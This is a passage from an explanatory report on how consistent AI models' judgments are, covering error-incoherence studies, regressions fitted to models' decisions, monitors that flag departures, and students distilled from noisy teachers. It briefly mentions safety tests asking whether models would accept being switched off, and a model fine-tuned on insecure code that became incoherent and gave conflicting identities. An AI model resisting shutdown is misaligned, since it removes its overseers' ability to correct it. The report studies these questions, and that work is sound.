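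### Longer reasoning and larger models

The experiments covered two sets of multiple-choice questions (GPQA, on graduate-level science, and MMLU, on general knowledge), 500 software repairs from the SWE-bench benchmark, and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, all from 2025. For the software repairs, the researchers recorded which automated tests each attempt passed and measured how far that result was from a full pass.

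The clearest result was that error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, was higher in groups of questions that the models reasoned about for longer. For software repairs, it rose with the number of actions the models took.

Questions that take more reasoning are usually harder, so difficulty rather than length may explain the more incoherent errors. To hold the question fixed, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but the errors in the longer half were considerably more incoherent. Raising the models' reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, so allowing more reasoning did not in itself make the errors less consistent.

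I don't think the comparison within questions is conclusive. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can be made to support any of them. Longer answers would then scatter more because of the question, whichever model was answering. A model may also write more in runs where it is already confused, in which case the length would be a symptom of the confusion.

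The refund shop doesn't need to know which explanation is right. If the AI is less consistent when it takes longer to answer, the shop can ask for a second answer whenever the first one took unusually long.

The effect of model size was mixed. On easy MMLU questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, the share stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. It also rose on the hardest questions for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function, and found that bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with intelligence inconsistent.

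### A large share of a small error

Error-incoherence measures the share of an AI's errors that are noise, not how many errors it makes. Suppose a small model gets 400 of 1,000 refund requests wrong and 150 of those errors are noise, while a large model gets 20 wrong and 18 of those are noise. Noise makes up 90% of the large model's errors and 38% of the small one's. But a perfect model of each one's policy could catch at most 18 of the large model's errors and 150 of the small one's.

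Something like this may have happened as the models grew. Graham and colleagues reanalysed Hägele's data for the three open model families, using the 20% of MMLU questions that each family's largest model reasoned about longest. They measured how spread out the answers were, how often two answers to the same question disagreed, how often an answer differed from the model's most common one, and how often a model got a question wrong that it usually got right. All four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family, and they fell on GPQA too.

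So larger models are more consistent by these measures, even where variance makes up a larger share of their remaining error. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a similar pattern in agents: models that behave more consistently on repeated runs of one task also tend to be more accurate. A fitted model of a stronger AI should therefore have fewer accidental errors to correct, though those errors may be a larger share of the total.

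### When the most common answer is right

Graham and colleagues also found something odd in the formula behind Hägele's main multiple-choice results. The formula uses logarithms instead of squared distances and defines the average answer as a geometric mean. A single zero would make a geometric mean zero, so the code replaces each zero with 10⁻¹².

In the first example, the AI chose A in 60% of its answers, so 40% of the values for A are 10⁻¹² and the rest are practically 1. Their geometric mean is about 10⁻⁴·⁸. For B, 70% of the values are 10⁻¹², and the mean is about 10⁻⁸·⁴. A's mean is about 4,000 times larger than B's, so A gets more than 99.9% after the code rescales the options to add up to 1. The "average answer" is therefore almost exactly A. Since A is the correct answer, the bias is practically zero. This formula counts the whole error as variance, compared with 68% when using squared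 distances.

So whenever the most common answer is right, nearly all the error counts as variance, no matter how rarely the AI makes a mistake. Graham and colleagues illustrate this with invented sets of nine answers to a question with three options. The last column adds the result of replacing all nine answers with the most common one.

| Correct answers | First wrong option | Second wrong option | Error-incoherence | Effect of using the most common answer |
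|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | Removes the only error |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | Adds an error |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | Removes all five errors |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | Depends on how the tie is broken |

This is an odd way to describe coherence. An AI that answers every question correctly eight times out of nine gets the highest possible incoherence score, while one that is wrong eight times out of nine gets a low score. Graham and colleagues show that the formula alone could produce the rise in incoherence scores with model size, because a better model has fewer questions that it always gets wrong.

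For judgmental bootstrapping, though, the first row is the case where recovering the settled policy would help, because the policy is right and following it would remove the one error. The way the formula treats such questions makes it a poor measure of how scattered an AI's behaviour is but a fairly good guide to how many of its errors a model of its policy might catch.

Graham and colleagues show that, across many questions, the measure is roughly the number of answers that differ from the AI's most common answer divided by the number that are wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 refund decisions, the settled policy was wrong in 100 cases and 5% of decisions flipped at random, which gave 50 flips and 140 errors. The measure would be 50/140, or 36%, while a perfect model of the policy could flag 45/140, or 32%, of the errors. The measure is slightly too high because five of the flips turned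 wrong decisions into right ones.

This shortcut applies to tests where the AI picks a single option. In their main tests of Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues instead asked for a probability for each option, which allows more graded answers. They report that both formats gave similar results.

### Nearly one position per question

An AI's answers can vary for reasons other than inconsistency. An AI choosing between two equally good restaurants may not always name the same one, and an ambiguous question can have several reasonable answers. Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short questions for which neither explanation seemed plausible, because the stakes were high or the right answer was clear. One was whether it is fine to drive home after four beers in two hours. The models could answer in their own words, so an AI that always said a question was unclear would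 count as consistent.

The researchers collected 20 answers per question from each model, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted them into mutually incompatible positions. If the positions have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the effective number of positions is

exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

Twenty compatible answers give 1, and an even split between two positions gives 2. If one answer in twenty contradicts the others, the result is 1.22.

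Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, averaged about 1.06. All 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. On questions like these, a fitted model would have very little noise to remove, and most of the remaining errors would be ones the AI made every time.

But twenty answers can easily miss a rare slip. If an AI contradicts itself in 1% of its answers, the chance of seeing at least one contradiction in twenty is only 18%. A shop that handles 5,000 requests a month would still get about fifty contradictions. The shop's disputed requests are also less clear than the researchers' questions, which they chose partly because a good AI ought to answer them consistently.

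Training can make an AI much less consistent. The researchers tested versions of GPT-4.1 further trained on narrow sets of examples. The version trained to write insecure computer code averaged about 2.4 positions per question. When they asked it twenty times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. It also lost 16 points on a maths test, so some of its contradictions may reflect lost ability. Two versions trained on politically slanted economics kept their maths ability but were also inconsistent. They became as consistent as the original when the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary training data. If the refund shop trains its AI on a narrow set of past decisions, it should repeat its consistency tests afterwards.

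Graham and colleagues also tested the effect of the prompt by asking each of 20 factual questions in three ways, for example neutrally, with a promised tip and with a threat. They separated the spread of answers within each version from the extra spread that appeared when they pooled the versions. If the shop's AI approved a request every time in two versions and refused it every time in the third, all the spread would come from differences between versions. For models with appreciable spread, most of it was within versions, so these cues mattered less than random variation. Every standard model gave compatible answers across all three versions on at least 17 of the 20 questions.

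### Decisions that contradict stated beliefs

An AI can also be inconsistent within a single answer. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, asked models to estimate the probability of an event and then decide whether to act on it, given the cost of each kind of mistake. In one case, the event was a student dropping out. Unnecessary support cost 100, and failing to support a student who then dropped out cost 1,000. Acting is the better choice whenever the probability is at least

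cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of holding back wrongly)

which is 100/1,100, or 9%. A model that puts the risk at 30% and does nothing contradicts itself, whether or not the student drops out.

Yamin and colleagues tested six small models (2 to 12 billion parameters) on 200 cases from 20 datasets. When the models gave only a probability and a decision, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same answer. Size made little difference. Reasoning step by step helped the three most capable models, which then contradicted themselves in 5% to 8% of cases. The high rates may not apply to leading models, which Yamin and colleagues note were imperfect but fairly coherent in other evaluations.

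The models' beliefs also moved when they shouldn't have. The evidence about the student is the same whether or not the prompt mentions costs, but the models' estimates changed once it did. Some of that change is ordinary sampling noise, so the researchers worked out how much to expect from noise alone. If σ_C is the spread of the estimates that come with a decision, and σ_A the spread of those given without one, the expected difference between one of the former and the average of five of the latter is about

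0.80 × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

With both spreads at 0.10, noise alone would produce an average difference of about 0.09. For the models that answered without reasoning, the shift exceeded noise by 0.16 to 0.24.

Yamin and colleagues then trained the models to keep the average of their five earlier estimates and to choose the action that followed from it. The training used no information about real outcomes. As in judgmental bootstrapping, the beliefs came from the decision maker, but the researchers supplied the rule for acting on them.

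Training models to give short answers reduced contradictions in every test and cut the excess shift in beliefs to between 0.02 and 0.12. The drop in contradictions carried over well to subjects left out of the training, but less well to new ways of presenting the costs, such as a bet instead of an insurance payment. When a whole type of presentation was new, 16% to 43% of decisions still contradicted the stated belief. The excess shift, however, rose by at most 0.02 with new presentations but became two to three times as large with new subjects.

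Models trained to reason through the calculation did better on familiar presentations, where the best three contradicted themselves less than 2% of the time. But on entirely new types of presentation, three of the six did worse than they had when reasoning step by step before training.

These contradictions may be systematic rather than random. Suppose an AI ignores how bad each kind of error is and acts whenever it thinks the event is more likely than not. In the student example, it would contradict itself whenever its estimate fell between 9% and 50%, always by failing to act. A model fitted to its decisions would learn the same rule and reproduce all of those mistakes.

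The refund shop could also catch these errors by asking the AI to give, with each decision, the probability that the shop owes the refund. If wrongly approving a request costs the shop $40 and wrongly refusing one costs $160 in lost business, the AI should approve whenever that probability is at least 20%. If it gives a probability of 35% and refuses, the shop can flag the case without a fitted model or any data on outcomes. A person still has to review the request, because the 35% estimate could be wrong and the refusal right.

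## Simple models fitted to language models' judgments

A model fitted to a leading AI's judgments would probably copy most of the AI's errors on clear questions, so the model's value depends on how good the AI's policy is. Several recent studies have examined AI policies by running regressions on the AIs' judgments, much as Hoffman and Goldberg did with clinicians. Most of these studies also had correct answers to compare the judgments with.

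### Predictable credit decisions

In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) had five language models judge 1,000 German consumer credit applications. Each application came with twenty cues, such as the size of the loan and the applicant's credit history. The criterion was the bank's own record of whether the applicant was a good or bad risk. Weller and Barkett fitted one logistic regression to each language model's decisions and another to the bank's records.

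The regressions predicted the AIs' decisions well. Given one application that an AI approved and one that it refused, that AI's regression scored the approved one higher 91% to 94% of the time, depending on the AI. But the AIs matched the bank's record only 44% to 54% of the time on a sample of 600 with equal numbers of good and bad risks, where a coin toss would get 50%. The regression on the bank's record got 71.5%, so the cues contained useful information that the AIs used badly.

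One of the five, DeepSeek-v3.2, refused 94.5% of the applicants. The one-line model "refuse everybody" therefore has a fidelity of 94.5%. It is right about exactly half of the sample, compared with 52.5% for DeepSeek itself. But using it to choose which decisions to review would find fewer errors than checking the same number at random. The percentages imply that DeepSeek approved 33 applicants, 24 of them good risks. A reviewer who checked those 33 departures from the rule would find 9 errors, a rate of 27%, compared with 47.5% over all 600 decisions. That is a lift of about 0.6.

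Weller and Barkett compare two policies by taking the cosine of the angle between their lists of regression weights. The cosine is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions and −1 if they are in the same proportions but with opposite signs. It equals G when the cues are uncorrelated and on the same scale. In the credit task, the cosines between the AIs' weights and the bank's ranged from −0.25 to 0.06.

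Weller and Barkett also tested ten AIs on 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights about the right to a fair trial, using 45 yes-or-no cues. The cosines ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini, and AIs with higher cosines agreed with the court more often (correlation 0.85). The models with the highest and lowest cosines came from the same company, so an AI's brand doesn't reliably indicate how it weights the cues.

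When the researchers described the court's weights in the prompt, GPT-5.4-nano's cosine rose by 0.91. A business that knows the right weights could try this before building a model to replace its AI, but it doesn't always work. In the credit task, no cosine rose above 0.21.

The bank's own policy was part of the problem there. It gave sizeable weights to an applicant's sex and marital status and to being a foreign worker, so matching it more closely would have partly meant copying the bank's prejudices. After the researchers described that policy, the AIs relied more on the applicant's checking account and the length of the loan, but not on sex or foreign-worker status.

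Fitted weights help find such problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 57% of cases, which did not fit the weights the regression estimated from its decisions. A bank can also set an unwanted cue's weight to zero in a fitted model, which is much harder inside a language model. Correlated cues may still carry some of the removed cue's effect.

### A single cue can capture a policy

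In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six language models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone, sorting patients by urgency and investing money. Each participant rated the risk and then chose an action. A regression predicted the action from that rating alone.

An AI usually chose the same action when it gave similar ratings. The share of decisions that matched its usual choice for that level of risk averaged 99.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 80% for Grok 4, the least consistent of the six AIs. A departure from such a regular policy would be easy to spot. These figures don't show that the policy is sensible, because the researchers did not score the actions against a correct answer.

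An AI's policy can also be consistent within one task but quite different in another. Of the six AIs, Grok 4 was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. A monitor fitted to its drone decisions would wrongly predict its decisions in a hospital.

### Weights that point the wrong way

Laubrock measured the matching index G itself and found that it was often negative. The study asked six open-weight language models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, whether a human or an AI had written each of 300 short German chat messages. Students wrote 61 of the messages. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote the other 239, with instructions to sound like someone in a private group chat. The models saw only the first 25 words of each message.

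The models often gave almost every text the same verdict, so Laubrock used the probabilities behind the verdicts. Each judgment was the log-probability of "AI" minus that of "human", averaged over both orders of the two options. The regressions used 34 cues, including word length, sentence length, readability and the share of nouns. The regressions predicted authorship with an R_e of 0.56, or 0.40 on messages left out of the fit.

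In the versions trained to act as assistants, most models weighted the cues in the wrong direction. They treated long words, nouns, adjectives and hard-to-read text as signs of an AI. In this collection, however, the students used more long words and adjectives, while the AI messages had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary. Laubrock suggests, but couldn't test, that the models relied on an outdated picture of AI writing as formal and elaborate. OLMo 2 doesn't fit that explanation, since its G was positive (0.37).

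The training itself seems to have caused much of the negative G. Before training, Qwen3's G was already −0.53, but the other models' values were between −0.28 and −0.04.

A fitted model's validity is G times R_e. The table gives that product for both values of R_e, next to the validity of the language models' own judgments. The last column is converted from Laubrock's measure of sensitivity, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

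| | G | Fitted model, R_e = 0.40 | Fitted model, R_e = 0.56 | Language model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.49 | −0.20 | −0.27 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.58 | −0.23 | −0.32 | −0.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.61 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, after its first stage of assistant training | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.32 | −0.28 |

The 0.40 is the better estimate for new messages, because a regression with 34 cues and 300 cases fits many chance patterns. On either figure, a fitted model would rank the messages backwards, but it would not be clearly worse than the language model it came from. This is because Laubrock's way of reading the judgments had already removed most of the noise. It did not sample words at random, and it averaged over both orders, which cancelled the preference for one position.

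A service that asks the AI once and uses that single sampled answer would get noisier judgments. Suppose the noise lowers Gemma 3 12B's R_s to 0.60, and its departures from the linear policy are uncorrelated with the truth. Its judgments would then correlate with the truth at −0.58 × 0.40 × 0.60 = −0.14. A model fitted to thousands of them would recover the policy and correlate with the truth at −0.23. Given one AI message and one human message, Gemma would pick the wrong one as the AI's about 60 times in 100, and the fitted model about 66 times.

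Reversing the fitted model's sign to correct for the negative G would work for these chats but could fail on other texts. When Laubrock trained classifiers on the Gemma models' internal activity to recognise AI-written news, the classifiers ranked the chats in the wrong order, because some features that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in chats. G therefore depends on both the AI and the set of cases, so the shop would need to replace the fifty investigated refund requests suggested earlier if it started selling different goods.

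Larger models may not have this problem. In a pilot with the same kind of messages, four commercial models rated their confidence. GPT-5.4-mini rated the AI message as more AI-like in only 20% to 34% of pairs, depending on the prompt, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 69% to 90%. But none of the four labeled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI. A model fitted to Opus's verdicts would also rarely label AI messages as AI, however well Opus ranked them.

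Laubrock also used 1,600 hotel reviews, half by real guests and half by people paid to invent a stay. Before the language models were trained as assistants, whether a review was positive or negative accounted for 41% to 90% of the variance in their judgments of whether it was genuine. Positive and negative reviews in the collection are equally likely to be fake, so this cue doesn't help identify fakes. At 90%, a simple model using only this cue would have a correlation of 0.95 with the language model's judgments and zero with whether the reviews were genuine.

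Assistant training mostly removed this habit but introduced another. The models now judged long, detailed reviews to be genuine, although length and detail barely predicted whether a review was genuine, and they ignored first-person pronouns, the most informative cue. With fifteen cues, excluding positive or negative tone, G was positive for every model but changed a lot in training. For Gemma 3 4B, it fell from 0.83 to 0.26, which would have lowered a fitted model's validity from 0.46 to 0.14. For Qwen3, it rose from 0.17 to 0.53, which would have raised the validity from 0.09 to 0.29. Customers should therefore test the policy again whenever a supplier updates an AI, even if the AI remains just as consistent.

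### Famous rivers and the order of the question

An AI can also use a poor policy even when it has the facts for a better one. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters questions such as which of two rivers is longer or which of two cities has more people. They also asked the models to estimate each length or population separately. Comparing the models' own estimates gave the right answer more often than their direct choices did. For example, a model might estimate that the Nile is more than twice as long as the Danube and still choose the Danube as the longer river.

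Lehmann and colleagues then tried to predict the choices from three surface cues: which name was more popular online, which name was closer in meaning to words like "longest" or "tallest", and which name came first. A logistic regression on these cues predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own numbers did. The numbers were better predictors for the larger models, though the regression was still competitive.

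The model was still rough. For atomic numbers and the heights of buildings, it predicted between 53% and 75% of the choices, depending on the AI, compared with about half for guessing. It was even less accurate as a way of choosing answers. In nine of the ten subjects, the more popular name was the right answer in 50% to 68% of pairs. For atomic numbers, it was right in only 24%, because the best-known elements, such as hydrogen and carbon, have low atomic numbers.

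The order of the names had the strongest effect of the three. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it favoured. Because the researchers recorded the order and know it is irrelevant, they can remove this bias completely by adjusting the fitted regression's constant so that neither position has an advantage. Unlike foreign-worker status, the order correlates with nothing else, so no other cue can reintroduce its effect. Asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers also removes the bias, without a regression.

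This experiment also shows how a flag can go wrong. Lehmann and colleagues sorted each choice by whether it agreed with the model's own numbers and with the regression:

| Agrees with its own numbers | Agrees with the regression | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Almost always right |
| Yes | No | Usually right |
| No | Yes | Usually wrong |
| No | No | Rare |

A monitor that flagged departures from the regression would flag the second and fourth rows. Cases in the fourth row are rare, so most flags would be on good answers, and the monitor would miss the mistakes in the third row because they follow the usual policy. Flagging answers that disagree with the AI's own numbers would catch the third row. This check requires only a second question and no record of past decisions, as does comparing a refund decision with the AI's stated probability.

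Larger models were better at choosing when to use their knowledge. At 32 billion parameters, the choices that followed the numbers tended to be those where the two numbers were far enough apart that even a rough estimate would give the right order. At one billion, the size of the gap made almost no difference. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, but their choices still sometimes contradicted their numbers.

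### When no single policy fits

A fitted model assumes that the AI's judgments follow a single policy. Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested this assumption in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026). They gave six AIs a description of a person's preferences about flights, apartments or hotel rooms, then asked two kinds of question. One asked for the most the person would pay for an item. The other showed two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to have no preference between them.

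If the AI's answers come from one set of values, each item x has a value U(x) in dollars. The average answer to the first question is then U(x). If the items x and y have listed prices p and q, the average answer to the second is

[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

Ford and colleagues let each item have any value at all and looked for the values that came closest to the average answers. They didn't try to calculate the values from an item's features, so a missing cue could not explain a poor fit. They write each answer as

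answer = what the best-fitting values imply + δ + ε

Here ε is sampling noise, which is new each time and averages zero. The discrepancy δ is specific to the question and recurs whenever someone asks it.

Suppose an AI's average answers are that a traveller would pay $200 for room X and $260 for room Y, but that if the rooms started at the same price, Y's price could rise by $100 before she stopped preferring it. The first two answers imply that Y is worth $60 more than X, while the third implies $100. The values that best fit all three answers are $187 for X and $273 for Y, which miss each answer by about $13. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of $20, the average of 15 has a standard error of about $5, which is too small to explain the gap. Averaging 1,500 answers to each question would reduce the standard error to about 50 cents, but the fitted values would still miss each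 average by about $13.

To test this, Ford and colleagues gave each AI nine groups of questions, asked each question 15 times, and simulated how large the misfit would be from sampling noise alone. Five of the six AIs had more misfit than noise could explain in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B did in four of them. The typical misfit was 2% to 6% of the listed price for flights and apartments and 19% to 45% for hotels, though the hotel questions had a different design. In 2% to 12.5% of the comparisons, the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers.

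The AI responds systematically to the form of the question, so this kind of misfit isn't noise that resampling would average away. It isn't necessarily error either, because either form might give the better answer. Ford and colleagues did not ask any people what they would pay, and they point out that an AI could pass their test with values that the person would reject.

This sort of misfit causes both false alarms and missed errors. Suppose an AI's usual answer to one question is $50 above the fitted value, single answers have a standard deviation of $20, and a monitor flags anything more than $40 from the fitted value. The monitor will flag 69% of normal answers to that question. If the AI slips and answers $60 lower than usual, its answer will be on average only $10 below the fitted value, and the monitor will miss about 93% of such slips. With a higher threshold, the monitor would raise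 fewer false alarms but miss even more slips.

The remedy is to fit a separate model to each form of question, or to include the question's form as a cue in a single model. If the refund shop asks its AI for a decision in some cases and a probability in others, it should not expect one set of weights to describe both.

### Consistent and still wrong

An AI can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model at Google DeepMind on 156 moral dilemmas from classic books. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments, compared every pair in both orders, and received a reward for the arguments that won. The training relied on the AI's own judgments, without correct answers. It differed from bootstrapping because nobody fitted a simple model to the AI's past decisions.

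On new dilemmas, the trained model changed its verdict when the options were swapped in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. It showed no clear improvement on three other tests. When researchers presented a conflict from each side in turn, it sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44%, compared with 45%). It accepted a questioner's framing slightly more often, and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

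The contrast between consistency and correctness is sharper in typed decision models, which are AIs that return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. Companies sell them as cheap judges of other AIs' work. Like the fitted models in this report, they turn a case into a score and do it almost identically every time, but they aren't made by fitting a few weights to one AI's past decisions. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, report that Perplexity's Decider is the language model Qwen3.8-27B, trained further on 626,033 examples. About 85% of these came from a collection of existing datasets, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol labelled an unknown number of the rest. The company behind Jev, another typed decision model, hasn't disclosed its training data. Because of this difference in training, results from typed decision models are evidence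 about consistency in general but don't test bootstrapping.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight typed decision models on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Six of the eight repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts when they received the same user questions and answers again. The researchers then changed things that should not matter, such as the order of the answers, or added a claim that most people preferred the worse one. They counted a bias when a change altered clearly more than 5 verdicts in 100 beyond those that altered on plain repetition. (For one of the twelve tests, which broke the reasoning in the better answer, the bias was a failure to change.)

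Every model was biased in at least three of the twelve tests, and one was biased in eight. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone reduced the typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Some of that drop may not be bias, because the rewriting could also have made the answers less clear. Changing the order of the answers is a better test of bias because it leaves the answers themselves unchanged. All eight models failed that test, but none of the five language models from 2026 did.

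Solar Decide showed the fewest biases, but it was also the least consistent of the eight, repeating only about 90% of its verdicts on the user questions. Random changes in verdicts can hide a bias by making the effect of each cue hard to measure, which is partly why seven of its twelve tests were inconclusive.

A second AI would not necessarily notice these mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took 84 of Jev's most confident errors in grading essays, dialogues and other texts, and had three ordinary language models judge the same items. The models repeated Jev's wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Some of these "errors" are debatable, because human raters had disagreed about most of the Jev items that had several ratings. Still, the overlap limited how much a second model could help. When the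 researchers simulated passing the decision models' least confident verdicts to one of these language models, accuracy was at most 2.7 percentage points higher than that of the best single judge, even with a threshold chosen in hindsight.

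## Students and decision trees trained on a noisy AI's outputs

Most of the fitted models so far have been regressions on a few cues, but a more flexible model, such as a small neural network or a decision tree with hundreds of branches, can also learn from an AI's past answers. Engineers call this *distillation*, with the fitted model as the *student* and the AI as the *teacher*. They usually do it to save money and expect to lose a little accuracy. But in some experiments the student was more accurate than its teacher, much as the models of clinicians were more accurate than the clinicians.

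### The majority label

Suppose the refund shop receives 200 requests of each of five kinds, and every request of the same kind has the same right answer. The AI answers 70% of each kind correctly, and its mistakes within a kind follow no pattern. A student that can tell the five kinds apart, but sees no other differences between requests, has to give one answer per kind. It agrees with the AI most often by giving the AI's most common answer for each kind, which is the right one because the AI gave it for 140 of the 200 requests. So the student gets every request right, although 30% of the labels it learned from were wrong.

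The result depends on where the mistakes are. Each of the AIs in this table is right 70% of the time overall:

| The AI's mistakes | AI's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time on all five kinds | 70% | 100% |
| Always wrong on one kind, right 87.5% of the time on the other four | 70% | 80% |
| Right 40% of the time on two kinds and 90% on the other three | 70% | 60% |

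In the second row, the student learns the wrong answer for one kind of case as thoroughly as it learns the right answers for the rest. In the third row, the AI is right 40% of the time, while the student is never right.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMAAA*, give the same argument in terms of how a neural network trains. Let y be 1 when the teacher's label is correct and 0 when it is not, and let S be the probability that the student gives to the correct answer. Training minimises the average of

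−y log S − (1 − y) log(1 − S)

If the teacher is right with probability p and the student gives the right answer probability S, the student's average loss is lowest where p/S = (1 − p)/(1 − S), so S = p. When p is above one half, choosing the answer with the higher probability always gives the right one.

This assumes plenty of labels for each kind. With only five per kind and a teacher that is right 70% of the time, the majority label is wrong in 16% of kinds. With 25 per kind, it is wrong in about 2%. But the teacher doesn't need to be right more than half the time if there are many possible answers. With ten options and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, a teacher that is right 20% of the time still gives the right answer more often than any other.

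The student must also be unable to recognise what triggers the AI's mistakes. A regression on the shop's five columns can't learn that the AI is harsh on bad spelling, because none of the columns records spelling. A student that reads the whole message will learn it, given enough examples. A more capable student is therefore more likely to copy such mistakes.

### Clean labels and noisy ones

*Multistage Collaborative Knowledge Distillation from a Large Language Model* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether a student filters out its teacher's errors. The teacher, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, was given 30 correct examples and had to use nested brackets to mark the grammatical structure of other sentences. The student, T5-Base, is a much smaller language model with 220 million parameters. It trained on the teacher's answers for thousands of sentences.

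The researchers scored both with F1, which combines the share of marked brackets that are correct with the share of correct brackets that were marked, and has a maximum of 100. The teacher scored 69.1 and the student 71.6 on news articles, and 60.0 and 63.8 on biomedical articles. The student also scored higher on two easier tasks, labelling the words in flight enquiries (89.5 against the teacher's 84.6) and in commands to a digital assistant (89.3 against 87.9). When T5-Base trained on 50 correct examples instead, it couldn't produce a well-formed structure for any sentence, so the student had learned to parse from the teacher's faulty labels.

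After training on 4,000 sentences, the student reproduced the teacher's labels almost exactly, including those faults, with an average F1 of about 97 against them and a median of 100. To find out how it could still beat the teacher on new sentences, the researchers picked 200 sentences whose labels it had reproduced perfectly. The teacher's labels were nearly correct for 100 of them, with an average F1 of 96.3 against the correct labels, and poor for the other 100, with an average of 31.8. The researchers then trained a new student without those 200 sentences and had it parse them.

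The new student agreed closely with the teacher on the clean sentences but poorly on the noisy ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the clean labels follow a general pattern, which a student can learn from other sentences, while the original student had memorised the noisy labels one by one. Memorising a wrong label for one sentence does little harm to a student's labelling of other sentences.

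Another possible explanation is that the noisy sentences were harder, since any two parsers will disagree more about a long, convoluted sentence than about a short one. Two wrong parses also rarely match, because a sentence has many possible wrong structures. The AI's mistakes can form a majority much more easily on a refund request, which has only one wrong answer.

A second test helps with the first of these doubts. The researchers divided new sentences into the half where the teacher did best and the half where it did worst. With enough training data, the student beat the teacher on the worst half, but so would any equally good parser, because that half includes sentences where the teacher did badly by chance. An equally good but unrelated parser should do clearly worse than the teacher on the best half, which includes sentences where the teacher did well by chance. The student nearly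 matched the teacher there, so it had kept most of what the teacher got right.

Because the student memorises its training labels, it can't correct them. Zhao and colleagues therefore split the sentences in two, trained one student on each half, and had each student relabel the half it had not seen. They then trained a third student on all the new labels. This raised the score on news from 71.6 to 73.9, and one more round raised it to 74.2, after which it stopped improving. If the refund shop uses a flexible student to check old decisions, it should likewise train the student on one set of decisions and use it to check another. A regression with five weights can't memorise thousands of decisions, so it needs this precaution much less.

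### A shrinking lead

In *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher*, Zhao (2023) tracked the same kind of student during training. The teacher was Codex, another OpenAI model, and the student again scored higher, with 77.2 to the teacher's 74.5 on news and 65.6 to 62.3 on biomedical text. The student learned the cleaner labels sooner than the noisier ones, even though the teacher's errors were not random. Partway through training, its answers were sometimes better than the labels it was learning to reproduce. Zhao used this to clean the data, keeping the labels that the student had matched best and replacing the others with a second student's labels. A final student trained on the cleaned data scored 78.6 on news and 69.0 on biomedical text.

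*LLMAAA* used ChatGPT's labels to train students that were versions of BERT, an older and far smaller language model. The tasks were to pick out names in Chinese and English texts and to identify relationships between people. The students averaged 79.2 and ChatGPT averaged 75.3. But the 500 texts that ChatGPT labelled were selected because the students' predictions on them were the least certain. When the researchers chose the texts at random instead, the students averaged 75.3, the same as ChatGPT.

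BERT was also well suited to these tasks. After training on only 100 examples labelled by people, it scored 73.0 on Chinese names, ahead of ChatGPT's 70.7. A student can beat its teacher by being better at the task to begin with, as well as by cancelling the teacher's errors. A plain regression starts with no ability at the task, so results like this one are a poor guide to how much it would gain.

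*Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2024) found that BERT students trained on GPT-4's labels did not outperform GPT-4. GPT-4 labeled texts for 14 tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a political speech mentions immigration. The median F1 was 59.2 for GPT-4 and 58.6 for the students.

| Teacher | Task | Teacher's F1 | Student's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
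| GPT-3 (*LLMAAA*) | Chinese names | 29.5 | 56.6 |
| ChatGPT (*LLMAAA*) | Chinese names | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4 (*LLMAAA*) | Chinese names | 73.7 | 74.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (Zhao and colleagues) | Grammar, news | 69.1 | 71.6 |
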